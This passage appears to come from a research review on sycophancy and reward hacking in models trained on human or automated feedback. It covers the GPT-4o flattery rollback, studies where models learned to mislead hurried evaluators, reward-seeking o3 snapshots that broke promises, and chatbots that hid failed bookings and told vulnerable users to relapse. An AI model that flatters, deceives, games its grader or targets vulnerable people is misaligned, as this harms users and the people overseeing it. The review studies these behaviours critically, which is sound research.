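In apparent contrast to these results, base models tested by Yang and colleagues abandoned correct answers in 59–78% of cases, but the user in that test kept pushing, with arguments and eventually citations. Both findings would make sense if base models yield to an argument but not to doubt expressed without one. However, Yao and colleagues also mention a study in which small base models gave way to a challenge without an argument about half the time, which fits this explanation less well.

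The evidence therefore counts against the idea that RLHF creates sycophancy from nothing, but it is compatible with the theory of Shapira and colleagues that RLHF changes how often a model gives answers it could already give. It also does not rule out human approval as a cause. Developers often fine-tune on answers written by other models, and if those models learned to please raters, a new model could pick up the habit by imitating them, before its own preference training. None of the open models was trained directly on the reactions of a chat app's users, unlike a version of ChatGPT in 2025.

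### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Users soon complained of absurd flattery. OpenAI admits in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model also validated doubts, fueled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

OpenAI trains its chat models with several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added another, based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It also changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of past conversations. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

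The earlier formula shows how a new signal can do this without replacing the old one. Suppose the main reward is one unit higher for correcting the user than for agreeing, which lowers agreement from 30% to 14%. If user ratings then add 1.5 units for agreement, the total reward is half a unit higher for agreeing. Agreement rises to 41%, even though the main reward hasn't changed. These numbers are invented, since OpenAI hasn't published the weights.

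OpenAI had several chances to catch the problem before launch:

- Offline evaluations, which run the model on fixed sets of test questions, generally looked good. None of those used to approve a launch measured sycophancy, although the company had been discussing the risk for some time.
- In A/B tests, the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it.
- Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. They were more concerned about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy.

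OpenAI launched the update despite the testers' unease because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision. The A/B test was poorly suited to finding the fault because it measured much the same thing as the new reward. If people give a thumbs-up to flattery, a flattering model will do well in both training and the test.

By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter post about the rollback, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. OpenAI also said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process and treat behavior problems as grounds for blocking a release.

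This is the best-known case of apparent exploitation by a chat model, and the tactic seems to have been emergent, since OpenAI says it did not intend it. The evidence that user ratings caused it is weaker than many retellings suggest. OpenAI wrote only that ratings "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses" and had likely amplified the shift. It did not publish a comparison with a version trained without the new ratings signal, so outsiders can't separate the ratings' effect from that of the other changes.

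Developers can also make a model sycophantic on purpose. The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize* reports that Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft manager, described developers using RLHF to train a model to flatter users after users reacted badly to honest assessments of their personalities. The developers knew what the training would reward, so the flattery was at least partly designed.

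### What sycophantic advice does to people

Agreement with a factual mistake is easy to check, but many people ask chatbots questions with no verifiable answer, such as whether they were right to skip a friend's wedding. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026, *Science*) compared personal advice from 11 models, including versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama, with advice from humans.

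The most widely quoted result is that the models affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans". The paper's charts show that this is a difference in percentage points, not a relative increase. On general requests for advice, human answers endorsed the user's action 39% of the time. The models averaged 48 points above that, so they endorsed users about 87% of the time, more than twice as often as people did. A relative increase of 48% would have put their average at only 58%, below even the least sycophantic of the 11 models, which was 38 points above the human rate, at about 77%.

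The percentages, including the 87% figure, leave out answers that took no clear side. For a typical model, only 885 of the 3,027 requests for advice produced an answer that explicitly endorsed or rejected the user's action.

The researchers also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on who was in the wrong. They picked posts in which readers had blamed the poster. On average, the models sided with the poster in 51% of these cases. The rate ranged from 18% for Gemini to 79% for Qwen, according to The Decoder. One poster had hung a bag of trash on a tree in a park without trash cans. The top human reply said that visitors to such parks should take their trash home, but GPT-4o praised the poster's intention to clean up.

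Sycophancy can be hard to notice. Stanford University (2026) reports that the models rarely told users outright that they were right and more often used neutral, academic language. One user had deceived a girlfriend for two years by pretending to be unemployed, and the model replied that these actions, "while unconventional", seemed to come from a genuine wish to understand the relationship.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people to test how such answers affect them. (A 2025 preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues gives figures of 50% and 1,604 people because it predates one of the experiments.) In two of the experiments, participants imagined being the person at fault in a conflict from Reddit and read either a sycophantic reply or a critical one. In the third, they spent eight rounds discussing a real conflict of their own with a chatbot that either endorsed their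 actions or did not. The table shows how much the sycophantic version changed people's ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with the other version.

| | Imagined conflict, varying the tone (804 people) | Imagined conflict, varying the stated source (801 people) | Real conflict, live chat (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conviction of being in the right | +2.04 | +1.53 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.45 | −1.03 | −0.49 |

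The effects were smaller but still clear when people discussed their own lives. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had received the critical version apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received the sycophantic version. This may be partly because the sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view.

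Participants nevertheless preferred the sycophantic replies, rating them 9–15% higher in quality. They also trusted the model 6–9% more and were 13% more willing to return to it with similar questions. Many called the model "objective" or "fair". Telling participants that a reply came from an AI rather than a person lowered their trust in it but did not protect them from its influence. A more machine-like tone did not protect them either.

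These experiments provide evidence that the same behavior can be bad for users and increase their approval. They don't show that optimization produced the behavior, because the researchers instructed the live chatbot to be sycophantic or not. The experiments also had no neutral version, so part of the difference may come from critical replies making people feel guiltier rather than from flattery making them feel more justified. The researchers explain that a neutral comparison was difficult because people tended to read neutral replies as approval.

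The imagined conflicts show most clearly whether people are worse off by their own standards, because outside readers had agreed on who was at fault. In the live chats, some participants may have been in the right, in which case a sycophantic answer would have been correct by luck. The study also measured people's intentions immediately after one conversation, not whether they later made up with anyone.

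The choice of human baseline is also open to question. Reddit users answering a stranger have little reason to be tactful, and friends often take one's side. In a letter to *Science* quoted by the blog Simanaitis Says (2026), Meng pointed out that people can be sycophantic too, and that reducing sycophancy might make AI systems seem less empathetic. In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response*, Cheng and colleagues accept that any single human baseline is imperfect, because people use the same chatbot as an adviser, an editor and an assistant. An imperfect baseline weakens the comparison with humans, but not the experiments, which compare two kinds of reply.

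### Conversations with delusional users

In the most serious reports, people came to believe, over weeks of conversation, that they had made a historic discovery or that their chatbot was conscious. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analyzed the chat logs of 19 people who said that using a chatbot, usually ChatGPT, had harmed them psychologically. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, an average of about 82 each.

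The researchers classified the messages using 28 categories of behavior. *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns* (Dupré, 2026) reports that more than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic. Some compared the user to Einstein or described an idea as worth a million dollars. Conversations tended to continue for longer when a chatbot endorsed a delusion, attributed great importance to the user or misrepresented its own abilities, according to a summary of the findings in *Characterizing the spiral*.

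We would expect that correlation if sycophancy holds people's attention, in which case tuning a system for long conversations would reward sycophancy. But the influence could run the other way. Someone with a delusion may write more messages and also draw more agreement from the model, since each message gives it more of the delusion to respond to.

All 19 people in the sample had reported harm, so the 70% figure can't be generalized to ordinary conversations, and the study can't show how often chatbots contribute to delusions. The study also didn't compare them with people who held similar beliefs and talked to a less agreeable chatbot, or to none. The evidence supports little more than Moore's statement to Dupré that chatbots "seem to encourage, or at least play a role in" these spirals.

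In a much larger analysis of ordinary use, Anthropic examined 1.5 million conversations with its Claude models and found some in which the AI undermined users' ability to make their own decisions. The Decoder reports that users at first rated these conversations positively. A reward based on immediate ratings would therefore have favored them. Anthropic concluded that reducing sycophancy would not be enough, because the risk also depends on how users behave, such as whether they treat the model as an authority.

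### More recent models

Cheng and colleagues tested an earlier generation of models, so their percentages are a poor guide to the chatbots people use at the end of 2026. Newer results suggest that the tendency has not disappeared. In an experiment by Hall and Hart, published in October 2026, 438 people discussed a relationship problem with one of three chatbots: one that validated their thinking, one that challenged it, or a popular model with its default settings. Lee (2026), in *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다*, a Korean blog post about the study, reports that people enjoyed the validating chatbot more and were keener to use it again, while those who talked to the challenging one felt they had learned more and wrote longer, more developed replies. The default model had much the same effects as the validating one on enjoyment and on how much people elaborated their thoughts.

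Two models can have similar effects while giving different answers, and users could enjoy a default model for reasons other than agreement. Yang and colleagues' tests of open models measure sycophancy more directly. The final versions of these models took the user's side on matters of opinion 92–94% of the time, and gave up correct answers under sustained pressure in 43–68% of cases. The models are small, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and larger commercial ones may behave differently. Because the studies use different tests, their results can't be compared with those for GPT-4o to determine whether sycophancy has risen or fallen since 2025.

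Instructions can reduce sycophancy. Lee describes simulations at Georgia Tech in which telling a model not to simply agree reduced its endorsement of delusions by 73.8%. A developer could make such an instruction the default, as OpenAI did in its emergency change to GPT-4o's system prompt, but users might not like the change. Hall and Hart's participants enjoyed the chatbot that challenged them less, even though they felt they had learned more from it.

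## Wrong answers that human evaluators accept

Sycophancy works on people who already hold a view. Evaluators with no view and little time can instead be misled by signs that usually accompany a good answer, such as length, a confident tone, tidy formatting, or a program that passes a quick test. Relying on these signs is reasonable while they track quality, but training can make them unreliable because they are often easier to improve than the answer itself.

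Suppose a model answers half its questions correctly, and evaluators approve 80% of the correct answers and 40% of the wrong ones. Its overall approval rate is then 60%. If training makes the wrong answers more convincing, so that evaluators approve 65% of them, the overall rate rises to 72.5%, although the model still answers only half its questions correctly. A reward based on approval would rise by the same amount if the model instead learned to answer 81% of its questions correctly, with its wrong answers no more convincing than before.

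### An experiment with hurried evaluators

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training on human feedback teaches models to convince real people that wrong answers are right. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Evaluators had the passage and three minutes to decide which answer was right. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which would take most people 15 minutes to read. In the other task, a model wrote a program to solve a problem, and evaluators had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. They could run the program on tests they wrote themselves.

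The researchers recruited 35 experienced readers from the freelance site Upwork to judge answers to questions, and 10 engineering and computer science students to judge programs. Evaluators earned more for correct judgments. Each task had 250 questions or problems, and evaluators did not know whether an answer came from the model before or after RL.

For the questions, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of arguments about such passages and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where people compare answers from two models. For the programs, they had too few human judgments to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests in the dataset. This approximated how evaluators checked programs in a pilot study, where they wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program.

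| | Questions, reward from judged arguments | Questions, reward from Arena votes | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers that evaluators accepted | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three setups. With the reward model that imitated judgments of arguments, evaluators ended up less accurate than chance. Their error rate in that setup rose more than their approval did, which suggests they also rejected more of the correct answers.

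Evaluators used their full three minutes on the questions both before and after RL, and spent slightly longer on the programs after RL, so laziness doesn't explain the results. Error rates rose for most evaluators in all three setups (71%, 76% and 90%), not just for a few gullible people.

Both versions of the question-answering model made up evidence, but the trained version did it more convincingly. In an argument about open-access journals, the trained version invented economic statistics, and an evaluator cited them as a reason for agreeing. It also picked out fragments of the passage that seemed to support a wrong answer. The untrained version sometimes defended one option and then switched to the other, which revealed that its argument was unreliable, while the trained version argued consistently for its choice.

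The trained programming model wrote wrong programs that passed every test the evaluators thought of. These programs had more tangled logic than the untrained model's, and fewer of the common mistakes that evaluators looked for first. One of them passed only 26.8% of the dataset's own tests. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3%, but evaluators found its error easily because the layout was clear.

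These tactics are emergent, since nobody specified them. The bias behind them is harder to identify, because an evaluator with three minutes can't check a long passage, and trusting a quoted statistic may be the best they can do.

### What a review of the code found

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, argue that faults in the training may explain much of the effect. Their review appeared in the blog track of ICLR, a machine learning conference. They reran the question-answering experiment with the reward model based on Arena votes. As in the original, the reward rose while accuracy slipped. But their trained models gave the same letter about 98% of the time, A in some runs and B in others. Even the starting model that the original researchers released answered B in 88.5% of cases.

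The code suggested why. The reward model was given the question, the two options and the argument, but not the passage, so it couldn't check whether a quotation was real or an answer was right. The model in training received only the first few hundred tokens of the passage. When the reviewers had GPT-4o compare the cut passages with the full ones, it judged that 86–88% no longer contained enough information to settle the question. If the model can't work out the right answer and the reward model can't check it, the model can improve its score only by becoming more persuasive.

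The programming task had milder faults. The experiment's code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. That limit may have favored dense programs, which would partly explain why the trained model's code was harder to read.

Chandna and colleagues then corrected the setup they had rerun by giving both models the full passage, switching to a newer model that could handle long texts, and having it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas the original study had found no gain. When they shortened the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. The original pattern therefore also depended on the choice of model or the wording of the prompt.

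In this replication, the reviewers did not repeat the human evaluations, so the higher accuracy doesn't show whether the remaining wrong answers became more convincing. Even if they did, evaluators might accept fewer wrong answers overall. If the acceptance rate for wrong answers still rose from 46.7% to 70.2%, evaluators would accept about 24 of the 51 wrong answers in every 100 before training, and about 20 of the 28 afterward.

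The reviewers also didn't rerun the programming experiment or the one with the other reward model, although that model lacked the passage too. They accept that training on human feedback gives models an incentive to mislead people, and that this has happened in products tuned on users' reactions. They doubt that the study shows how strong the incentive is in standard RLHF, which relies on paid annotators.

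According to Chandna and colleagues, the original team replied that the flaws in the reward models were an intrinsic part of the design. The team argued that real judges can't read a long article for every answer, so a reward model that doesn't see the article imitates them. They added that popular RL software often cuts off long inputs, and that they never prompted or rewarded the model to deceive people. The reviewers object that the paper doesn't mention these choices. An appendix table does list the reward model's inputs without the article. But it also omits the article from the inputs of the model being trained, which did see part of it, so readers could easily assume the table was just abbreviated.

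The reply is fairly persuasive about the reward model, because a hurried judge is in a similar position. It is less persuasive about the model in training, because a judge's haste is no reason to hide the passage from that model, and a developer who wanted correct answers would supply it.

The human judgments are still valid, so the study can support the narrower claim that a model optimized for a reward computed without access to the facts can learn to make wrong answers more convincing, even to people who have the facts in front of them. It is not good evidence that ordinary RLHF does this, or that an increase of 24 percentage points is typical. The programming result is stronger evidence because passing two easy tests is a realistic reward, but it comes from only ten evaluators.

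### Length, formatting and tone

Votes on Chatbot Arena also show which signs of quality people respond to outside an experiment. The site ranks models with the same kind of formula that developers use to fit reward models. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added terms for style in August 2024. With length alone, the formula becomes

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \text{logistic}\big(s_A - s_B + \gamma z\big), \qquad z = \frac{\ell_A - \ell_B}{\ell_A + \ell_B}$$

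where $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the models' scores, $\ell_A$ and $\ell_B$ are the lengths of the two answers, and $\gamma$ is the pull of length on voters. Dividing by the total length makes the difference relative. An answer of 520 tokens against one of 500 gives a $z$ of only 0.02, while 40 tokens against 20 gives 0.33. The full version has similar terms for headers, bold text and lists. Fitting everything at once estimates how the models would rank if their answers had the same style.

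The correction moved two small models, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini, below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. Length mattered far more than formatting. Li and colleagues caution that they could not completely separate length from quality. Working through a problem step by step, for example, makes an answer both longer and more likely to be right, so the correction may penalize some models for giving better answers.

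The site, now called Arena, later extended the correction to emojis and tone. It reports that very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Neutral answers lost to every tone except mildly negative. Very negative answers did surprisingly well, probably because some users ask a chatbot to insult them and enjoy it.

Preferring cheerful or well-formatted answers is not necessarily a bias. A book chapter published by Manning argues that if RLHF makes models more fun to use, that is a real benefit. The preference becomes a problem when style makes people overlook errors. *Style Over Substance* (2025) found that evaluators rated answers with factual errors above answers that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes. The paper proposed scoring accuracy separately from other qualities, which made language models better judges but did not significantly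 improve crowd workers' ratings, perhaps because the workers could not spot the errors.

### A model tuned for the leaderboard

In April 2025, Meta released its Llama 4 models and advertised that an "experimental chat version" of one of them, Maverick, had scored 1417 on the leaderboard, then called LMArena. The version that developers could download was different. LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental model "was a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted on a technology blog, Willison 2025). The site changed its policies and published more than 2,000 of the model's contests. According to The Decoder, the experimental version's answers in these contests were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons.

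Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* reports that LMArena then tested the ordinary version, which ranked around 32nd. Meta said it had tuned the experimental version for conversation. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that LMArena's rules did not explicitly forbid customized versions and that Meta had labeled this one experimental.

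The gap between the two versions is some of the best public evidence that tuning for human votes can raise a model's rank with little more than a change in style. It isn't a controlled comparison, because Meta didn't publish how it trained the experimental version or what else differed. For the same reason, it's unclear where the style came from. Meta was aiming for people's preferences, but its engineers may have asked for emoticons and long answers, or training may have reinforced these because they won votes. Arena later found that the experimental version ranked lower once the formula accounted for style and tone. Correcting for style reduces the reward for such tuning, and other leaderboards have adopted similar measures. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a leaderboard that adjusts for length, formatting and loading time.

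### When the reward model exaggerates people's tastes

A model trained with RLHF learns from a reward model, which may judge answers differently than people do. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) measured this difference for length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. The researchers had a language model rewrite an answer to add more of one feature, such as jargon. They then had it rewrite the result to remove that feature, so that both versions had been rewritten and differed mainly in that feature. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and the researchers compared the majority verdict with the choices of four reward models and three commercial language models acting as judges.

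The reward models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases, and more than half the time for jargon and vagueness. Overall, people were slightly less likely to choose an answer with more of a feature such as jargon or vagueness (a correlation of −0.12), while a strong reward model was more likely to choose it (+0.36).

The training data offers a possible explanation. When only one of two answers contained jargon, annotators had picked the one with jargon 54.4% of the time, perhaps because knowledgeable answers tend to use technical terms. A reward model can learn jargon as a shortcut and reward it even where it adds nothing. In *From Lists to Emojis*, having less than 1% of the training examples favor a particular format was enough to give the reward model a significant bias toward it.

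These results complicate any claim that a model trained with RLHF has exploited human bias. If the model fills its answers with jargon that people don't like, it has exploited the reward model rather than human bias, and people will notice. But reward model and human preferences about lists differed only about 15% of the time, so a model that learns to write lists is giving people something they favor.

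Bharadwaj and colleagues reduced the disagreement from 39.4% to 32.5% by training the reward models on extra examples in which the embellished answer lost. Newer work suggests that the problem persists. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports that even state-of-the-art reward models show biases, including overconfidence and a preference for the writing styles of particular models. *BiasReducer* (2026) tests reward models on seven superficial qualities, including an assertive tone and appeals to authority. It also includes a test built from recent Arena votes in which people rejected the longer or more heavily formatted answer.

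Fixing one bias can make another worse. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that reward models rely on several correlated signs of quality at once, so when developers stop rewarding length, training shifts toward the remaining signs, most likely sycophancy and expressed confidence. Some corrections for length also remove useful content. The paper cites experiments by Bu and colleagues in which two such corrections more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators had favored the longer answer.

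### Confident answers and long explanations

Confidence may be the most worrying of these substitutes, because people often treat it as a sign of accuracy, a tendency psychologists call the confidence heuristic. Wen and colleagues cite Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, who showed that people approve flawed answers that sound assertive, and Kabir and colleagues, who showed the same for long-winded answers. In Wen and colleagues' own study, evaluators checking answers about a passage were more often fully confident that a wrong answer was right after the model had undergone RL. The programming evaluators mostly chose 75% confidence, perhaps because they knew that errors in programs are easy to miss.

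In the same study, Wen and colleagues also trained a version of each model with a reward for true correctness. Correctness improved, and evaluators' acceptance of wrong answers rose much less than with the original rewards. But on the question-answering task, evaluators often said they were unsure, because the training had not made the explanations convincing. A developer who looked only at approval could have concluded that this more accurate model was hardly better. The result shows how much evaluators relied on the explanations, and it fits Li and Yin's experiments, in which altering only the explanation beside a recommendation changed people's decisions.

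*Machine Bullshit* (2025) examined the text of such answers. After RLHF, more than 80% of a model's responses received the top satisfaction rating, substantially more than before. In a product-recommendation test, the same training increased unverified claims, empty rhetoric, vague qualifiers and paltering (misleading someone with literally true statements). These measures describe the model's language and don't show whether readers came away with a false belief, which Wen and colleagues measured.

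### Graders that are not people

Much of today's RL uses automated grading instead of human ratings, such as running tests on a program or having a language model score an answer against a list of criteria. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) asked whether such training teaches a model to pursue whatever the grader rewards, even against the wishes of users or developers. Observing a model's behavior usually isn't enough to tell, because a good grader rewards what the developers want.

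The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated the two by changing what the model believed. They fine-tuned one copy on thousands of invented memos, articles and papers in which the grader rewards completing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. A second copy learned the reverse. Both copies then got a coding task that required a tool they had to promise a supervisor not to use.

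They ran this test on snapshots from an OpenAI o3 training run that included no safety training. An early snapshot broke its promise 40% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded completion and 24% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For a late snapshot, the figures were 87% and 9%. The late snapshot had already broken its promise about 87% of the time before reading any of the documents, so learning that the grader rewarded honesty changed its behavior. In a second test, the model faced penalties unless it falsified regulatory reports. Its belief about the grader again made a small difference for the early snapshot and a large one for the late snapshot.

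The pattern also appeared with harmless choices, such as single or double quotation marks in code. On average across 14 coding tests, later snapshots sided more with the grader, while their responses to conflicts between users and developers changed comparatively little. The trend was strong on some tests and uncertain on others. Because the snapshots came before any safety training, the percentages may not apply to the version of o3 that people used.

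No human bias was involved, so this is not in itself a case of exploitation. But RL needs only a score, and a model tends to pursue the score regardless of who or what assigns it. Højmark and colleagues count reward models, evaluation graders and monitoring systems as graders, and point out that when the grader is imperfect, a model can come to pursue what looks correct over what is correct.

Automated graders also respond to the cues that mislead hurried people. Feuer et al. (2025), in *Style Outweighs Substance*, found that language models acting as judges put style above factual accuracy and safety. In the tests by Bharadwaj and colleagues, such judges chose the sycophantic version of an answer about 75–85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time. Lists of criteria have a similar weakness. In one set of criteria described in *Reward Bias Substitution*, those that rewarded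 including something carried 90.2% of the weight, so longer answers tended to score higher. A model can therefore learn to write long, agreeable, polished answers even if no person rates them.

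## Language models trained on simulated users, buyers and voters

A simulated user is a language model that plays a person and supplies feedback for training another model. Simulated users are cheap to run, and they let researchers study training that would be unethical with real people, such as rewarding a chatbot for telling a recovering addict to relapse. The drawback is that any weakness the training exploits belongs to a language model rather than to a person. Either the researchers wrote the weakness into the model's instructions or the model already had it.

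Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, asked what happens when a developer trains a chatbot on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, as OpenAI partly did with GPT-4o. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already had safety training, and repeated four steps:

1. The chatbot responds to simulated users in invented situations. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 128,000 of these in advance.
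2. A language model takes the user's point of view and rates each response from 1 to 10.
3. The best-rated sixteenth of the conversations count as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. Out of 160 conversations, that makes ten of each.
4. A training method called KTO makes the chatbot more likely to respond as it did in the first group and less likely to respond as it did in the second.

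KTO suits this kind of feedback because, unlike standard RLHF, it can learn from separate ratings. The researchers continued until the ratings stopped rising.

### What the chatbot learned

They tried four settings, each with its own way of earning a high rating.

| Setting | What earned high ratings | What the chatbot learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk: the user feels tempted by drugs, theft, violence or the like | Supporting the temptation | Encourage it and leave out the risks |
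| Booking: the booking tool always fails, and the user can't see this | Not mentioning the failure | Claim success, ignore the error or talk the user out of booking |
| Advice: the user is unsure whether to try something harmful | The user going ahead and enjoying it | Play down the risks so that more users went ahead |
| Politics: the user hints at an opinion and asks for the chatbot's | Agreement | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

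Before this training, the chatbot behaved acceptably in almost all cases, except that it gave some bad answers in the advice conversations and tended to agree with users about politics. Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme. When a chef who had survived an overdose asked about taking heroin before a food critic's visit, the trained chatbot called it a great idea. It also encouraged a transplant patient to skip the medication that prevents organ rejection.

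This surprised the researchers, because a chatbot trained with KTO finds new behavior only through random variation in its responses, and the best-rated behavior conflicted with its safety training. Small differences between acceptable responses were apparently enough to start the drift. Williams and colleagues saw the same pattern in three of Google's Gemma 2 models, the largest with 27 billion parameters, so it isn't limited to one model. But all of these models are far weaker than the leading ones at the end of 2026.

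The chatbot developed these tactics without being told to use them, and the booking tool's error messages even included an instruction not to give false information. However, the researchers chose situations in which they expected harmful behavior to earn high ratings. The role of bias also differs between settings. A user who believes a false booking confirmation lacks information but isn't showing a bias. The therapy conversations come closer to exploiting bias, because they involve wanting validation and giving too much weight to current feelings.

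### Singling out two users in a hundred

Because not everyone in a therapy-like conversation would reward encouragement to relapse, Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with a mixture of users, most of whom gave high ratings to sound advice. Even when only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement, the chatbot learned to give it to them while responding appropriately to the others.

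The chatbot could tell vulnerable users from the others because each conversation came with background notes about the user, much like the memory feature of a commercial chatbot. The notes described the vulnerable users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent. To illustrate the difference, the researchers wrote two versions of the notes on Mateo, a restaurant owner who shouts at his staff and his wife. When the notes described him as receptive to feedback about his anger, the chatbot praised him for recognizing the harm and offered to help him find its causes. When they said he considered the chatbot infallible, it blamed his staff and family and told him to yell at them more often.

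Some invented ratings show why such a small group can matter. Suppose harmful encouragement earns a 9 from vulnerable users and a 2 from everyone else, while sound advice earns a 4 and an 8. If the chatbot can't tell the groups apart, it does best by giving everyone sound advice, unless more than about 55% of users are vulnerable. With 2% vulnerable, its average rating is

$$0.02 \times 4 + 0.98 \times 8 = 7.92$$

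If it can tell them apart, it earns more by giving each group what that group rewards:

$$0.02 \times 9 + 0.98 \times 8 = 8.02$$

Training therefore favors targeting, but the average rises by only 0.1, which a developer would hardly notice.

In follow-up experiments where half the users were vulnerable, the researchers replaced the word "gullible" with an arbitrary cue. Vulnerable users liked red, and the others liked blue. The chatbot learned to target the vulnerable users even faster than it had with the word "gullible". The researchers suggest that the word may have made it more cautious at first.

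Targeting was less accurate when the opening messages gave few or no clues and the chatbot had to learn whether a user was vulnerable from their next reply. It then behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% of those with other users. These follow-up experiments used equal numbers of vulnerable and other users, so they don't show that a chatbot could find a 2% minority from subtle clues. In the invented example, a chatbot that was unsure about a user would do better by giving sound advice, because most users reward it.

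### Safety data and filters

Williams and colleagues found that continuing to train the chatbot on examples of safe behavior did little to reduce the harm, even when two standard safety datasets made up as much as 75% of the training data.

They also had GPT-4o-mini judge each conversation and discard harmful ones before training. This often helped, though none of the four versions they tried was clearly best. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the chatbot from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the chatbot learned to discourage people from booking instead. One user wanted a film festival pass but worried that reading subtitles might be tiring. After the booking tool failed, the chatbot agreed and suggested trying a shorter film first. The judge often missed such nudges, even though its instructions described hiding an error from the user as deceptive.

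In therapy talk and politics, the judge removed most of the clearly harmful conversations, but the chatbot became harmful anyway by learning from borderline ones that the judge let through.

The researchers then ran three public tests on the chatbots from the therapy setting. The first two measure sycophancy, one in answers to factual questions and the other in feedback on a user's work. The third measures toxic language. Higher scores are worse.

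| Chatbot | Sycophancy in answers | Sycophancy in feedback | Toxic language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Trained with all users vulnerable | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Trained with 2% of users vulnerable | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Trained with added safety data | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.04 |

The tests showed some warning signs for the chatbot trained only with vulnerable users, but none for the one that targeted 2% of users. Adding safety data made the chatbot look better than the original model, although it still encouraged harmful behavior in therapy conversations. A test can catch targeting only if it includes the kind of user the chatbot targets and enough conversations for rare cases to appear.

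Williams and colleagues also asked a trained chatbot to write out its reasoning before responding. The reasoning almost always presented harmful advice as good for the user. In the case of a man three days off methamphetamine, the reasoning was that a small dose would help him keep his job. When notes described the same man as open to other ways of managing stress, the reasoning was instead a plan to warn him about relapsing. The researchers caution that written reasoning may not reflect how a model arrives at its response.

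### Competing for buyers, voters and likes

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to write sales pitches for electronics listed on Amazon, campaign statements for real congressional candidates, and social media posts about news articles. They prompted the models to stay faithful to the product description, biography or article. They did not give their simulated people any particular weakness.

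For each item, a model wrote two messages, and GPT-4o-mini simulated 20 people who each chose one. The simplest training method, rejection fine-tuning, trained the model to imitate whichever message the majority preferred. A second method, text feedback, also trained it to predict the reasons the simulated people gave.

El and Zou then tested the models on 1,024 new items per task. They compared each one head-to-head with the original model, so a gain of 6 points means winning 56% of choices instead of 50%. Another model, GPT-4o, checked the messages for harmful content. The table shows the figures from the paper's summary and the rates they are based on.

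| Task | Gain in choices won | Type of content | Share of messages, before → after | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 6.3 points | Deceptive marketing | 2.28% → 2.60% | 14.0% |
| Elections | 4.9 points | Disinformation | 5.70% → 6.97% | 22.3% |
| Elections | 4.9 points | Populist language | 26.69% → 30.01% | 12.5% |
| Social media | 7.5 points | Disinformation | 1.66% → 4.79% | 188.6% |
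| Social media | 7.5 points | Encouraging unsafe acts | 1.60% → 1.86% | 16.3% |

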